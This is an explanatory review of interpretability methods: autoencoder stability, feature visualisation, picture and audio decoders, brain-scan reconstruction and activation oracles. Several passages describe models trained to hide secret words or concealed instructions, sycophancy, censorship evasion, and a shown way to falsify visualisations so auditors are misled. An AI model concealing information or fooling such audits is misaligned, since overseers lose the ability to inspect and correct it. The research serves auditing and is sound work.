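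Comparing separately trained autoencoders is a reliable test only if they are well trained. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that on a small transformer trained for arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, while the similarity between separately trained autoencoders kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that after short training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the autoencoders' feature directions agree hardly better than random ones. Someone who stopped training at that point could blame the target model for instability that comes from the autoencoder.

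A feature can be unstable without being false. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions from different runs lay in much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions differed. Two autoencoders may therefore represent the same content but divide it into different features. The same activation would then get different labels, and a reader who saw only one set could mistake the autoencoder's division of the content for the model's own. This is a particular problem for researchers who use the labels to audit a model.

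## Pictures and sounds decoded from internal states

For a model that processes images or sound, researchers can turn an internal state into a picture or an audio clip instead of describing it with a written label. The result can convey textures and tones that have no name. But an internal state rarely contains enough information to determine every pixel or every instant of a recording, so the decoding tool has to fill in the rest.

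### Searching for the strongest picture

Feature visualisation searches for the picture that most strongly activates one unit of a network, such as a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation s(x), then adjusts the pixels to increase it.

An unrestricted search can end in fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add a penalty R(x) for unnatural qualities, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and maximise

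s(x) − λR(x),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the penalty acts as a hidden assumption about what pictures look like. If a unit responds equally to a sharp edge and a blurred one, this penalty will make the picture show a blurred edge, and a viewer may conclude that the unit prefers blur.

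Even a perfect search finds only the image that a unit responds to most strongly. Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness x and y, each between 0 and 1. Unit A responds with 0.9x + 0.1y and unit B with 0.1x + 0.9y. Both respond most to (1, 1) and least to (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But A responds to (1, 0) with 0.9, and B with 0.1.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that knowing which inputs give a neural network unit its highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are, does not guarantee that one can tell whether its response to a new image will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The proof only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible unit, so visualisations of these inputs could still be informative about the units that training usually produces.

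Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a developer could falsify the pictures. They gave Inception-V1, an image classifier, a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a visualisation in progress. One unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but during visualisation it responds to doughnuts, so the resulting picture shows a doughnut. When they manipulated every unit in the last layer this way, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a second network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on feature visualisations if the developer might have falsified them.

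Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such circuits, so the researchers also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They made a visualisation for each class, such as "cat", fed it back into the network and compared the activations at every layer with those for real cat photographs. On a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0, the visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a cat visualisation's activations were about as similar to a cat photograph's as a pizza photograph's were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

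The visualisations scored low in early layers, which might reasonably reflect differences from photographs in colour and fine texture, but they also scored low in layers that other researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using the pictures to explore hypotheses rather than confirm them. They tested only one network's last-layer units, for which the correct class is known.

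### Letting a generator draw the picture

Newer methods replace the handwritten penalty with a generator, usually a diffusion model, which has learned to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise step by step. Zhou and colleagues used one to picture features of the vision model DINOv3. At each step, they nudged the emerging picture towards a higher activation of the chosen feature. Ideally, this produces a picture x with a probability proportional to

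p(x) · exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the generator would have drawn x anyway and β is the strength of the nudge. The method is meant to keep pictures both natural and relevant to the feature.

The factor p(x) is also where the generator's own contribution enters. Suppose a feature responds to stripes and nothing else, with activation 1 for any striped picture and 0 for the rest. Suppose also that the generator draws zebras nine times as often as striped shirts. With β = 10, the results are:

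| Picture | Share before steering | Activation | Share after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.9% | 1 | 89.6% |
| Striped shirt | 0.1% | 1 | 10.0% |
| No stripes | 99.0% | 0 | 0.4% |

A viewer who sees four such pictures will probably label the feature "zebras", even though only the stripes come from the feature and the generator added the animal. A larger β would not help, because it raises the probability of both kinds of striped picture by the same factor.

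Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures depend on the generator. When they replaced it with one trained only on faces, an automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. In a blind comparison, people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly four pictures of a feature showed a shared concept. The original generator's pictures averaged about 2.9, and those from two older methods about 2. But the zebra pictures would also do well on this test, because it doesn't measure whether the shared concept comes from the feature.

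Very different pictures can activate a feature almost equally, so a high activation also doesn't show that the feature accounts for everything in the picture. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered the generator towards a feature and a text prompt about a great white shark at the same time. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the pictures' match with the prompt rose about tenfold and their content changed markedly.

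A generator can also decode a whole representation instead of picturing one feature. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained diffusion models to draw an image from the 2,048 numbers that a vision network computes for it. They drew many pictures from the same representation, starting from different noise, and treated whatever stayed the same across the pictures as in the representation and whatever varied as absent from it. By this criterion, some networks retained the colours of the background and the size of the object, while smaller representations further along in the same networks kept only the general content.

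When the decoded pictures were fed back into the vision network, the original image was almost always the closest match in a set of 50,000. The pictures therefore preserved what the network measures, but this test can't detect details that the generator added and the network ignores.

The rule of Bordes and colleagues also fails when the generator has a strong bias. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a diffusion model that drew a red sign when asked for "a white stop sign on the road". Suppressing the model's internal feature for red usually didn't help, because features for the object raised it again. The sign was reliably white only when the researchers also suppressed three of these object features. A decoder with the same bias could draw a red sign every time from a representation that contains no colour. Under the rule, the red would then count as part of the representation.

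### Convincing pictures from scrambled brain data

Researchers who reconstruct what a person saw from brain scans face the same problem. In their pipelines, a regression translates brain activity into the features that an image generator accepts, and the generator then draws a picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two such pipelines that use text-guided diffusion models.

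Both pipelines had produced realistic results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues tested them on another dataset, designed so that the test and training pictures had no categories in common. The reconstructions still looked realistic, but they were often wrong. Even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the pipelines produced a realistic scene. An older method that relies less on a generator gave recognisable results on both datasets.

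They then scrambled the brain data for one of the pipelines by shuffling each voxel's measurements among the test pictures (a voxel is a small block of brain tissue). This destroyed any information about which picture the person had seen. Following a selection rule from the original study, they generated five pictures each time and kept the one most similar to the correct answer. The results were still convincing, partly because the selection rule uses the answer that the pipeline is supposed to find.

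The rest lies in the data. The photographs fell into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and most test pictures closely resembled training pictures. A linear regression can only return weighted sums of the features it saw in training:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the features of the training pictures, and the brain data affect only the weights m. Suppose all the training pictures are airplanes with features (1, 0, 0) or giraffes with features (0, 1, 0). The regression then cannot predict the features of a clock, (0, 0, 1), because the third entry of every prediction is zero. The generator receives some mixture of airplane and giraffe features and draws it in realistic detail. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". When they left one group of pictures out of the training data, the regression often failed to identify that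 group for any picture in it.

A common score hides this failure. It checks whether a reconstruction is closer to the right picture than to another picture from the test set. If the test set has k equally large categories, and the pipeline recognises the category perfectly but nothing else, the expected score is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1.

With only two categories this is already 75%, well above the 50% expected by chance.

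To find out how much of the error came from the generator, Shirakawa and colleagues left out the brain data and gave the generator the true features computed from each original picture, a test they call a recovery check. The text-guided pipelines produced images with similar content but different details, so they would have lost those details even with a perfect reading of the brain. The older method's images came close to the originals.

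Any method that learns to map a network's activations to a generator's input can collapse in the same way if its training examples are too similar, even without the noise of a brain scan. The generator will make the result look just as convincing.

Reconstructions are harder to check when there is no original to compare them with, such as when a person imagines a picture. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose measuring how much a reconstruction's score depends on the brain signal, using uninformative signals from the same category for comparison. A high score with almost no dependence would mean that the generator supplied most of the reconstruction. The restriction to one category matters because a pipeline could otherwise pass by decoding only "giraffe" from the signal and making up the rest. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on independent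 data.

### How a decoder makes sound

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 44,100 for each second. Models usually work with something more compact, such as a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment. A vocoder is a network that turns a spectrogram or similar features into a waveform. A neural codec consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses audio and a decoder that restores it.

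*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the parts of a model that listens and speaks fit together. An encoder turns incoming speech into lists of numbers or discrete tokens, a sequence model processes these and generates new ones, and a speech decoder turns the output into a waveform. Researchers can make an internal feature audible by changing its strength in the sequence model and listening to what the model produces. They can also train a separate decoder to turn an internal activation directly into sound.

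A decoder that outputs audio must produce a complete sound, even if the activation represents only part of one. Suppose an activation represents the words "good morning" but not who is speaking or how high the voice is. Recorded speech always has a voice and a pitch, so the decoder has to supply both. If its developers trained it on a single speaker, it will probably use that speaker's voice. A listener could then mistakenly think the target model had represented that voice.

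McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, trained three narrow decoders, one on strings, one on drums and one on the recordings of a single pop singer, then examined their inner layers. With simple test sounds as input, the activity of individual units had an average correlation of 0.45 with pitch and 0.76 with tempo, about five and nine times the level expected by chance. This shows that the decoders themselves process pitch and tempo, and could therefore distort them. It is not evidence that a decoder invents a melody, because a decoder needs some such information to reproduce its input.

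A decoder's design can add smoothness and echo to the sounds it produces. The decoder in *Toward a Sparse and Interpretable Audio Codec* (Vinyard, 2025) makes every sound from a burst of noise, a set of fading resonances and room reverberation. The input controls how these combine, but even a harsh electronic click has to pass through the same stages, so if it comes out with a gentle fade, the decoder may have added it.

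Glytsos and McFee (2026), in *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, measured how much of a recording survives this kind of decoding. They trained a copy of a music-generating diffusion model for each of several audio encoders, to rebuild five-second clips from that encoder's output. They tested whether each rebuilt clip was closer to its own source than to any of the other 26,366 test clips. They also ran an automatic tagger on each source clip and its rebuilt version and counted how many of the top ten tags matched.

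| Encoder output | Own source ranked first | Matching tags |
|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 0.4% | 73% |
| CLAP, one list of numbers per clip | 0.6% | 75% |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequencies | 9.4% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept separate | 35.2% | 81% |
| EnCodec | 89.4% | 85% |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 100% | 91% |

VGGish and CLAP were trained to classify sounds or match them with text. Clips rebuilt from their output often had the right instruments and general character but the wrong pitch or timing. A listener who doesn't know the source hears what sounds like a complete piece of music and can't tell which notes the decoder made up. Glytsos and McFee give no tag score for unrelated clips, so part of the 73% tag score may reflect what most music has in common.

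The last two rows of the table show how much the result depends on the decoder. EnCodec is a codec, so its encoder's output should contain nearly all of the recording. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, clips from EnCodec's own decoder had an average similarity of 0.89 to their sources, compared with 0.47 for clips from the retrained music generator. Part of the difference arose because the generator's version left out a value that EnCodec uses to set the volume. Someone who saw only the 0.47 could easily blame the encoder for losses that occurred in the decoder.

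### Calculating a decoder's false tone

Some of what a decoder adds is predictable from its design. Most audio decoders start with few values per second and increase the number in several upsampling layers. A layer with stride 2 doubles the number by putting a zero between neighbouring values, then slides a learned filter along the list to fill the gaps.

Suppose the input is constant (1, 1, 1, …) and the filter is (0.5, 0.8, 0.5). When the centre of the filter is on an original value, both neighbours are zero and the output is 0.8. When it is on an inserted zero, the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The layer has turned a constant input into an output that alternates between 0.8 and 1.

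Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, use this effect to predict where false tones can appear. One of their examples is the voice-cloning system OpenVoice, which produces 22,050 values per second and has four upsampling layers with strides 8, 8, 2 and 2. Working backwards from the output gives the rate at each layer:

| Layer | Stride | Values per second, in | Values per second, out |
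|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 86.1 | 689.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 689.1 | 5,512.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5,512.5 | 11,025 |
| 4 | 2 | 11,025 | 22,050 |

The third layer's vibration repeats every two output values. At 11,025 values per second, that makes

11,025 / 2 = 5,512.5 repetitions per second,

which is a high-pitched tone of 5,512.5 Hz. The general rule is that a layer can add tones at multiples of its input rate.

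The design fixes the possible frequencies, but the learned filter determines how loud each tone is. With the filter (0.5, 1, 0.5), both outputs in the example would be 1 and the tone would disappear. Later layers can also weaken a tone or add copies of it at other frequencies.

CosyVoice2, another speech generator, builds its final waveform from short overlapping frames. It produces 24,000 values per second and starts a new frame every four values, so tones can appear at 24,000 / 4 = 6,000 Hz. An earlier layer also leaves a peak at 2,000 Hz, which the frames can shift to 2 × 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. Liu and Liu found narrow peaks near both 6,000 and 10,000 Hz in the average spectrum of 200 CosyVoice2 recordings.

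Tests without meaningful input confirm that such tones come from the decoder. *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018) describes a test that passed single pulses through an untrained generator with random weights and averaged the results over 1,000 random versions. Sharp peaks appeared at multiples of the layers' rates, such as 250 Hz and 1,000 Hz. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) shows regular ripples in the spectrum of an upsampled signal whose input was flat.

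These studies were mostly about sound quality or detecting fake audio, but interpretability researchers can use them too. If every clip decoded from a speech model's features has a faint whistle at 5,512.5 Hz, researchers can calculate whether the decoder is a likely cause. No such calculation exists for a voice or melody that the decoder has learned to supply.

### Hearing features without trusting the decoder

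Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out the decoder. *AudioSAE* (2026) examines sparse autoencoder features of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT, and sorts them by whether speech, music or other sounds activate them. A researcher can listen to the original recordings that activate a feature, without a vocoder adding anything. But the recordings contain much besides what activates the feature, so the listener has to guess what the recordings have in common. This brings back the problems of choosing examples and writing labels.

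*Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (2021) studies a network that generates speech. The values in its middle layers already unfold over time, so they can be used directly as waveforms. This works only for networks of that kind, and a language model's residual stream can't be used directly as sound in the same way.

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) connects features with acoustic concepts, so their meaning does not depend on how a decoded clip sounds to a listener. According to the paper, current audio models cannot yet reliably label features automatically, as language models do for text.

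*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) extracts features from MusicGen's residual stream and changes them to steer the music it generates. MusicGen's output passes through a codec decoder whether or not it is steered, so comparing steered with unsteered music controls for whatever the decoder adds to both. The decoder may still respond differently if steering gives it unusual input.

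### Decoding the unaltered input first

Researchers can make the same comparison for any picture or sound decoder. Before interpreting an edited representation, they decode the unedited one and compare the result with the original input. This control extends the recovery check that Shirakawa and colleagues used for pictures.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a feature contributes to a recording of a voice. The average pitch is 220 Hz in the original, and the decoded versions have these values:

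| Recording | Pitch |
|---|---|
| Original | 220 Hz |
| Decoded without changes | 200 Hz |
| Decoded with the feature removed | 190 Hz |

Suppose that decoding a recording from its internal representation lowers the pitch by 20 Hz, and that removing a feature from the representation before decoding lowers it by 30 Hz in total. At most 10 Hz of that drop is evidence about the feature, because the other 20 Hz occurs without the edit. To measure the effect of an edit, researchers should therefore compare the edited output with the output decoded from the unedited representation, not with the original recording. If the decoder starts from random noise, they should use the same noise for both outputs and repeat the comparison with several different noise samples.

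Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GRIDEX*, carried out the first half of this comparison for vocoders. They compared real speech with versions rebuilt by four vocoders, so the words and speaker were the same in each pair. They divided each spectrogram into 16 regions and found the three that had changed most. Between two recordings rebuilt by HiFiGAN, the top-three regions overlapped by 43% on average (shared regions as a percentage of all regions in either top three), compared with 12% by chance. For the other three vocoders, the overlap was between 19% and 39%. A vocoder therefore tends to distort the same parts of the spectrum across recordings, and researchers can learn the pattern before they edit anything. However, the method ranks changes by size, and people may not be able to hear a large change in a spectrogram.

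When D(h) differs from x, the control alone doesn't show whether the representation lacked the information or the decoder failed to use it. A second decoder can help. If EnCodec's own decoder restores a clip well and another decoder does not, the information was in the representation. If both fail, either explanation is still possible.

A good match can also mislead. A decoder that always draws stop signs red will match a photograph of a red stop sign whether or not the representation includes the colour. The control is therefore more informative with unusual inputs, such as a white stop sign or a familiar tune played at the wrong speed, for which the decoder's usual output would be wrong.

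Editing can also push a representation outside the range of the decoder's training data. The decoder may then add artifacts to D(h′) that are not in D(h), and subtracting D(h) from D(h′) will not remove them. A random edit of the same size gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the random edit also changes the pitch by 10 Hz, the researcher has no reason to attribute the change to the feature.

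## Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in plain English. Researchers can ask it, for example, whether the target model thinks it is being tested, whereas a lens, a feature label or a picture decoder gives them one fixed kind of output. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first general-purpose oracles, building on narrower question-answering models by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024).

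### How an oracle learns to answer

An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model. Suppose a researcher wants to ask about three activations from layer 18. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then three question marks as placeholders, then the question, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the software then adds a target activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

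h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (0, 10) and v is (3, 4), the software stretches v from length 5 to length 10, which gives (6, 8), and adds this to h to get h′, which is (6, 18). The remaining layers process h′, and the oracle writes its answer. Training adjusts a small set of weights added to the oracle and leaves the target model unchanged.

This formula discards the length of v. If v were (30, 40), h′ would be the same, so the oracle can't distinguish a strong activation from a weak one. This probably matters little for whole activations, because transformer layers rescale their input. It matters more when researchers insert the difference between two models' activations, since the length of that difference shows how much the models differ.

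Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true |
| System prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer questions about the target model's standing instructions, such as what tone it should use |

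Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one GPU.

### Finding what a model hides

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles, which were trained only on activations from the original models, on further-trained versions that concealed something. In one test, based on the game Taboo, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, a model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle recovered them in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. In a third, a model had learned to assume its user was a particular gender, and the oracle correctly identified that gender about 97% of the time, where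 guessing would give 50%.

The fourth test used models trained to give bad advice, for example about risky investments. The researchers gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, and an auditing agent tried to work out from the oracle's descriptions what the training was about. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the topic but not that the advice was bad. An older tool that needed tuning for each task did equally well.

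On three of the four tests, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including prompting the model. The exception was the test with encoded instructions, which Anthropic says ordinary prompting can get the model to reveal. Anthropic has since tried oracles in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Two ways to be right for the wrong reason

Suppose a researcher takes the activation at "the" in "Miles Davis plays the", asks which instrument comes next, and the oracle answers "trumpet". The activation may represent a trumpet, or it may represent only the name, in which case the oracle could recover the words "Miles Davis" and infer the answer from them. Recovering the text in this way is called text inversion, and it is directly rewarded by context prediction, which makes up 60% of the training examples.

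The second confound is the oracle's own knowledge. In the example, the oracle would have to supply the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet. If the question were more suggestive, such as "Which instrument does this famous jazz trumpeter play?", it could answer without the activation. Anthropic warns that an oracle could also combine clues about a user to infer, for example, that the user is Irish, even if the target model never made that inference.

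Researchers can test for these confounds in three ways. They can give an ordinary language model the text and the question. If it does as well as the oracle, text inversion could explain the oracle's score. They can also run the oracle without activations to see how much it gets right from the question alone. In a matched-token test, they give the oracle activations from identical tokens in two different contexts, so the tokens themselves can't account for a difference between its answers.

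### Questions about invented people

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied such controls to two forerunners of activation oracles. One, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training. The other, Latent Interpretation Tuning or LIT, is the method of Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. The questions came from an established benchmark with six categories of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

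| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text and question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

LIT never saw the text, so it must have got something from the activations, but that may have been only the text itself. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations of layer 15 and gave its reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model. Llama's answers were right 64% of the time on average, the same as LIT's. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a translator gets anything from the activations beyond the input text.

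They then designed a test in which the text would not help. They trained target models on biographies of invented people, including each person's country and favourite food, and gave the translators activations from prompts about these people. In the first version, the facts fitted the names, so a person with an Egyptian name might come from Egypt. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before training the target, this fell to 3%. On activations from the shuffled model, LIT's and Patchscopes' answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, which suggests that they were guessing from the names. In a third version, with invented countries and foods as well, both scored zero.

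The zero could also mean that the facts were not in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue this about their own version of the shuffled test. Their target models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, so the models may not have stored the facts robustly. The oracles for the open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% for untrained models, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. Text inversion can't explain these results, because the prompt contained only a name. Some correct answers could still come from guessing popular sports and foods. Running the trained oracles without activations would show how many.

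In their last experiment, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the translator, LIT, but not to the target, so the target could not have stored them. A faithful translator should then score zero, but LIT gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the category. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses. Whether LIT guessed or remembered, it was adding facts that the target had never learned.

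### Vague answers and matched tokens

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released, mostly on Qwen3 32B as it reasoned through problems. A language model judged 49.4% of 77 answers to be vague or generic. For example, the oracle often reported that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which could apply to almost any maths problem. More specific answers were sometimes wrong. The oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA" when the problem was about arranging plates in a circle, and it mentioned eggs laid by hens when the problem was about ice cubes in a frying pan.

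The researchers designed three tests in which text inversion would not help the oracle. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it. One of its answers was 10, which it gave for problems whose solutions were −8,369, 909, 2,408 and 138. The target may not have solved such hard problems by then, but the oracle gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1. The right number may have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, but the researchers didn't check.

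The second was a matched-token test. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was complete and the other lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They chose 54 neutral phrases from the target model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

| Condition | Problem | Phrase | Oracle reports missing information |
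|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | Model's own | 59% |
| B | Incomplete | Model's own | 78% |
| C | Incomplete | Copied from A | 57% |

A and C have the same phrases but different problems, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. The share changed by 21 percentage points between B and C, which have the same problems but different phrases. The oracle seems to have responded to the wording and hardly at all to whether the problem could be solved. It also never identified the missing fact. However, nobody used a probe to check whether the activations at these neutral phrases carried the information.

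The third test concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Jakkli and colleagues found prompts on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed Qwen's answer, although its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. They tested the oracle on ten prompts with a hint and ten without. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random sycophantic case gets a higher score than a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The oracle reached 0.60 with activations from the whole response. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but it was scored on its own training examples, which it could have memorised, so the comparison doesn't show how much information the oracle missed.

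### Better answers without activations

The no-activation control gave the clearest example of an oracle using its own knowledge. Qwen3 models evade or lie about some topics that the Chinese government censors. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether the target was hiding information about three of these topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine answers with activations and in seven of nine without them. An ordinary Qwen model that read the transcript detected it in five of nine.

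Nine answers are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse. But the oracle is a retrained copy of Qwen and has learned the same facts, so it could answer without the activations. The researchers think its training also weakened the censorship, which would make it more willing to report those facts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of their study, recommends running oracles without activations as a standard check.

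In another experiment, researchers asked an activation oracle why a reasoning model was about to backtrack, for example by writing "Wait". The oracle's explanation was both correct and specific at about 10% of 2,300 such points. This fell to about 5% when the researchers excluded explanations that a language model could work out from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to backtrack, keeping the probed tokens the same. The oracle's explanation changed correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a word from just before those tokens. In one, the model had checked only the last digit of 17 × 23, and the oracle reported uncertainty "beyond the last digit". The oracle must have read this from the activations, since it never saw the text, but a person could have learned the same thing from the previous sentence of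 the model's reasoning.

### A faint trace of pirates

The oracle did well when researchers altered the activations directly. Jakkli and colleagues steered the target model with a vector for pirates, so weakly that its reply about its day hardly changed. A language model that read the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". Neither text inversion nor general knowledge can explain the oracle's answer, because the text and the question didn't contain any hint of pirates.

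This success may also help explain why the oracles do well on models that hide secrets. If the extra training adds a consistent vector to a model's activations, as Jakkli and colleagues suggest, finding the secret is similar to detecting steering. Ordinary reasoning doesn't necessarily leave such a consistent trace.

Oracles also did better on tasks close to their training. When predicting the previous tokens in a chain of reasoning, the oracle scored 0.45 (1 would be perfect), while a language model that saw only the tokens at the probed positions scored 0.20. The oracle also chose the right reason for backtracking from four options in 66% of cases, compared with 47% for the text-only model. But that test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

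### Redesigned oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems by changing the training. They thought the old system prompt questions encouraged guessing, because the activations often didn't contain the answers. They replaced these with questions written by a language model, which split a target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also trained on text the target model had written, used activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted vectors.

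On the researchers' new tests, where chance scores 0 and a perfect oracle scores 1, the original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new one scored 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310. A separate score for how specific the answers were rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucinations at first became more common, which the researchers attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that could be proved wrong. A score for avoiding hallucinations then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as the researchers added the other changes. They still describe the gains in capability as marginal and say the oracles hallucinate frequently.

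Bauer and colleagues also dispute the sycophancy result. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" whatever the question, so counting correct answers makes them look useless. But they can still give the token "yes" a higher score for sycophantic cases than for others. On a similar task, the original oracle got only 50% of answers right but had an AUC of 0.83. The bias towards "no" would explain Jakkli and colleagues' result only if they calculated their AUC from written answers, since an AUC based on token scores accounts for that bias.

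An oracle's accuracy also depends on how many activations it receives. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was backtracking, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed more than about 20 to outscore a model that read the whole text.

Even with better training, it is unclear whether oracles find anything that other methods can't. On narrow tasks, the oracles trained by Bauer and colleagues often matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. In an early run, the researchers also trained a model to answer the same questions from the preceding text instead of activations. It did about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with access to an oracle predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents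 that only read its transcripts.

### How much confidence an answer deserves

An oracle's correct answers and its guesses sound alike. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to tell them apart, using four oracles and 20 secret words from the Taboo game. The task controls for both confounds. The secret word is never in the text, so an oracle can't get it right by text inversion. Without activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. When the oracles answered in free text, they were right 22% to 43% of the time.

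A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are correct. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose an oracle gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half with 30% confidence and gets 20% right. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 20 percentage points.

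The simplest score is the probability the oracle gives to the word it writes. Torrielli and colleagues compared this with resampling, in which they asked the same question 20 times with some randomness and used the share of answers that matched the most common one. They also tried forced choice, in which the oracle scores each of the 20 candidate words instead of writing freely.

| Oracle | Correct, free text | Correct, forced choice | Calibration error, word probability | Calibration error, resampling |
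|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 25.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 3.7% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 15.1% | 13.4% |

Resampling cut the error from 25.5% to 5.7% on Qwen3-8B, but at the same level of randomness it increased the error on two of the other oracles. Torrielli and colleagues still recommend it for free-text answers when there are no known cases to tune on, because its worst result was better than any other free-text method's worst. With five known secret words, an auditor can choose a better level of randomness for each oracle. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless; the Gemma-2-9B oracle, for example, answered "100" almost every time.

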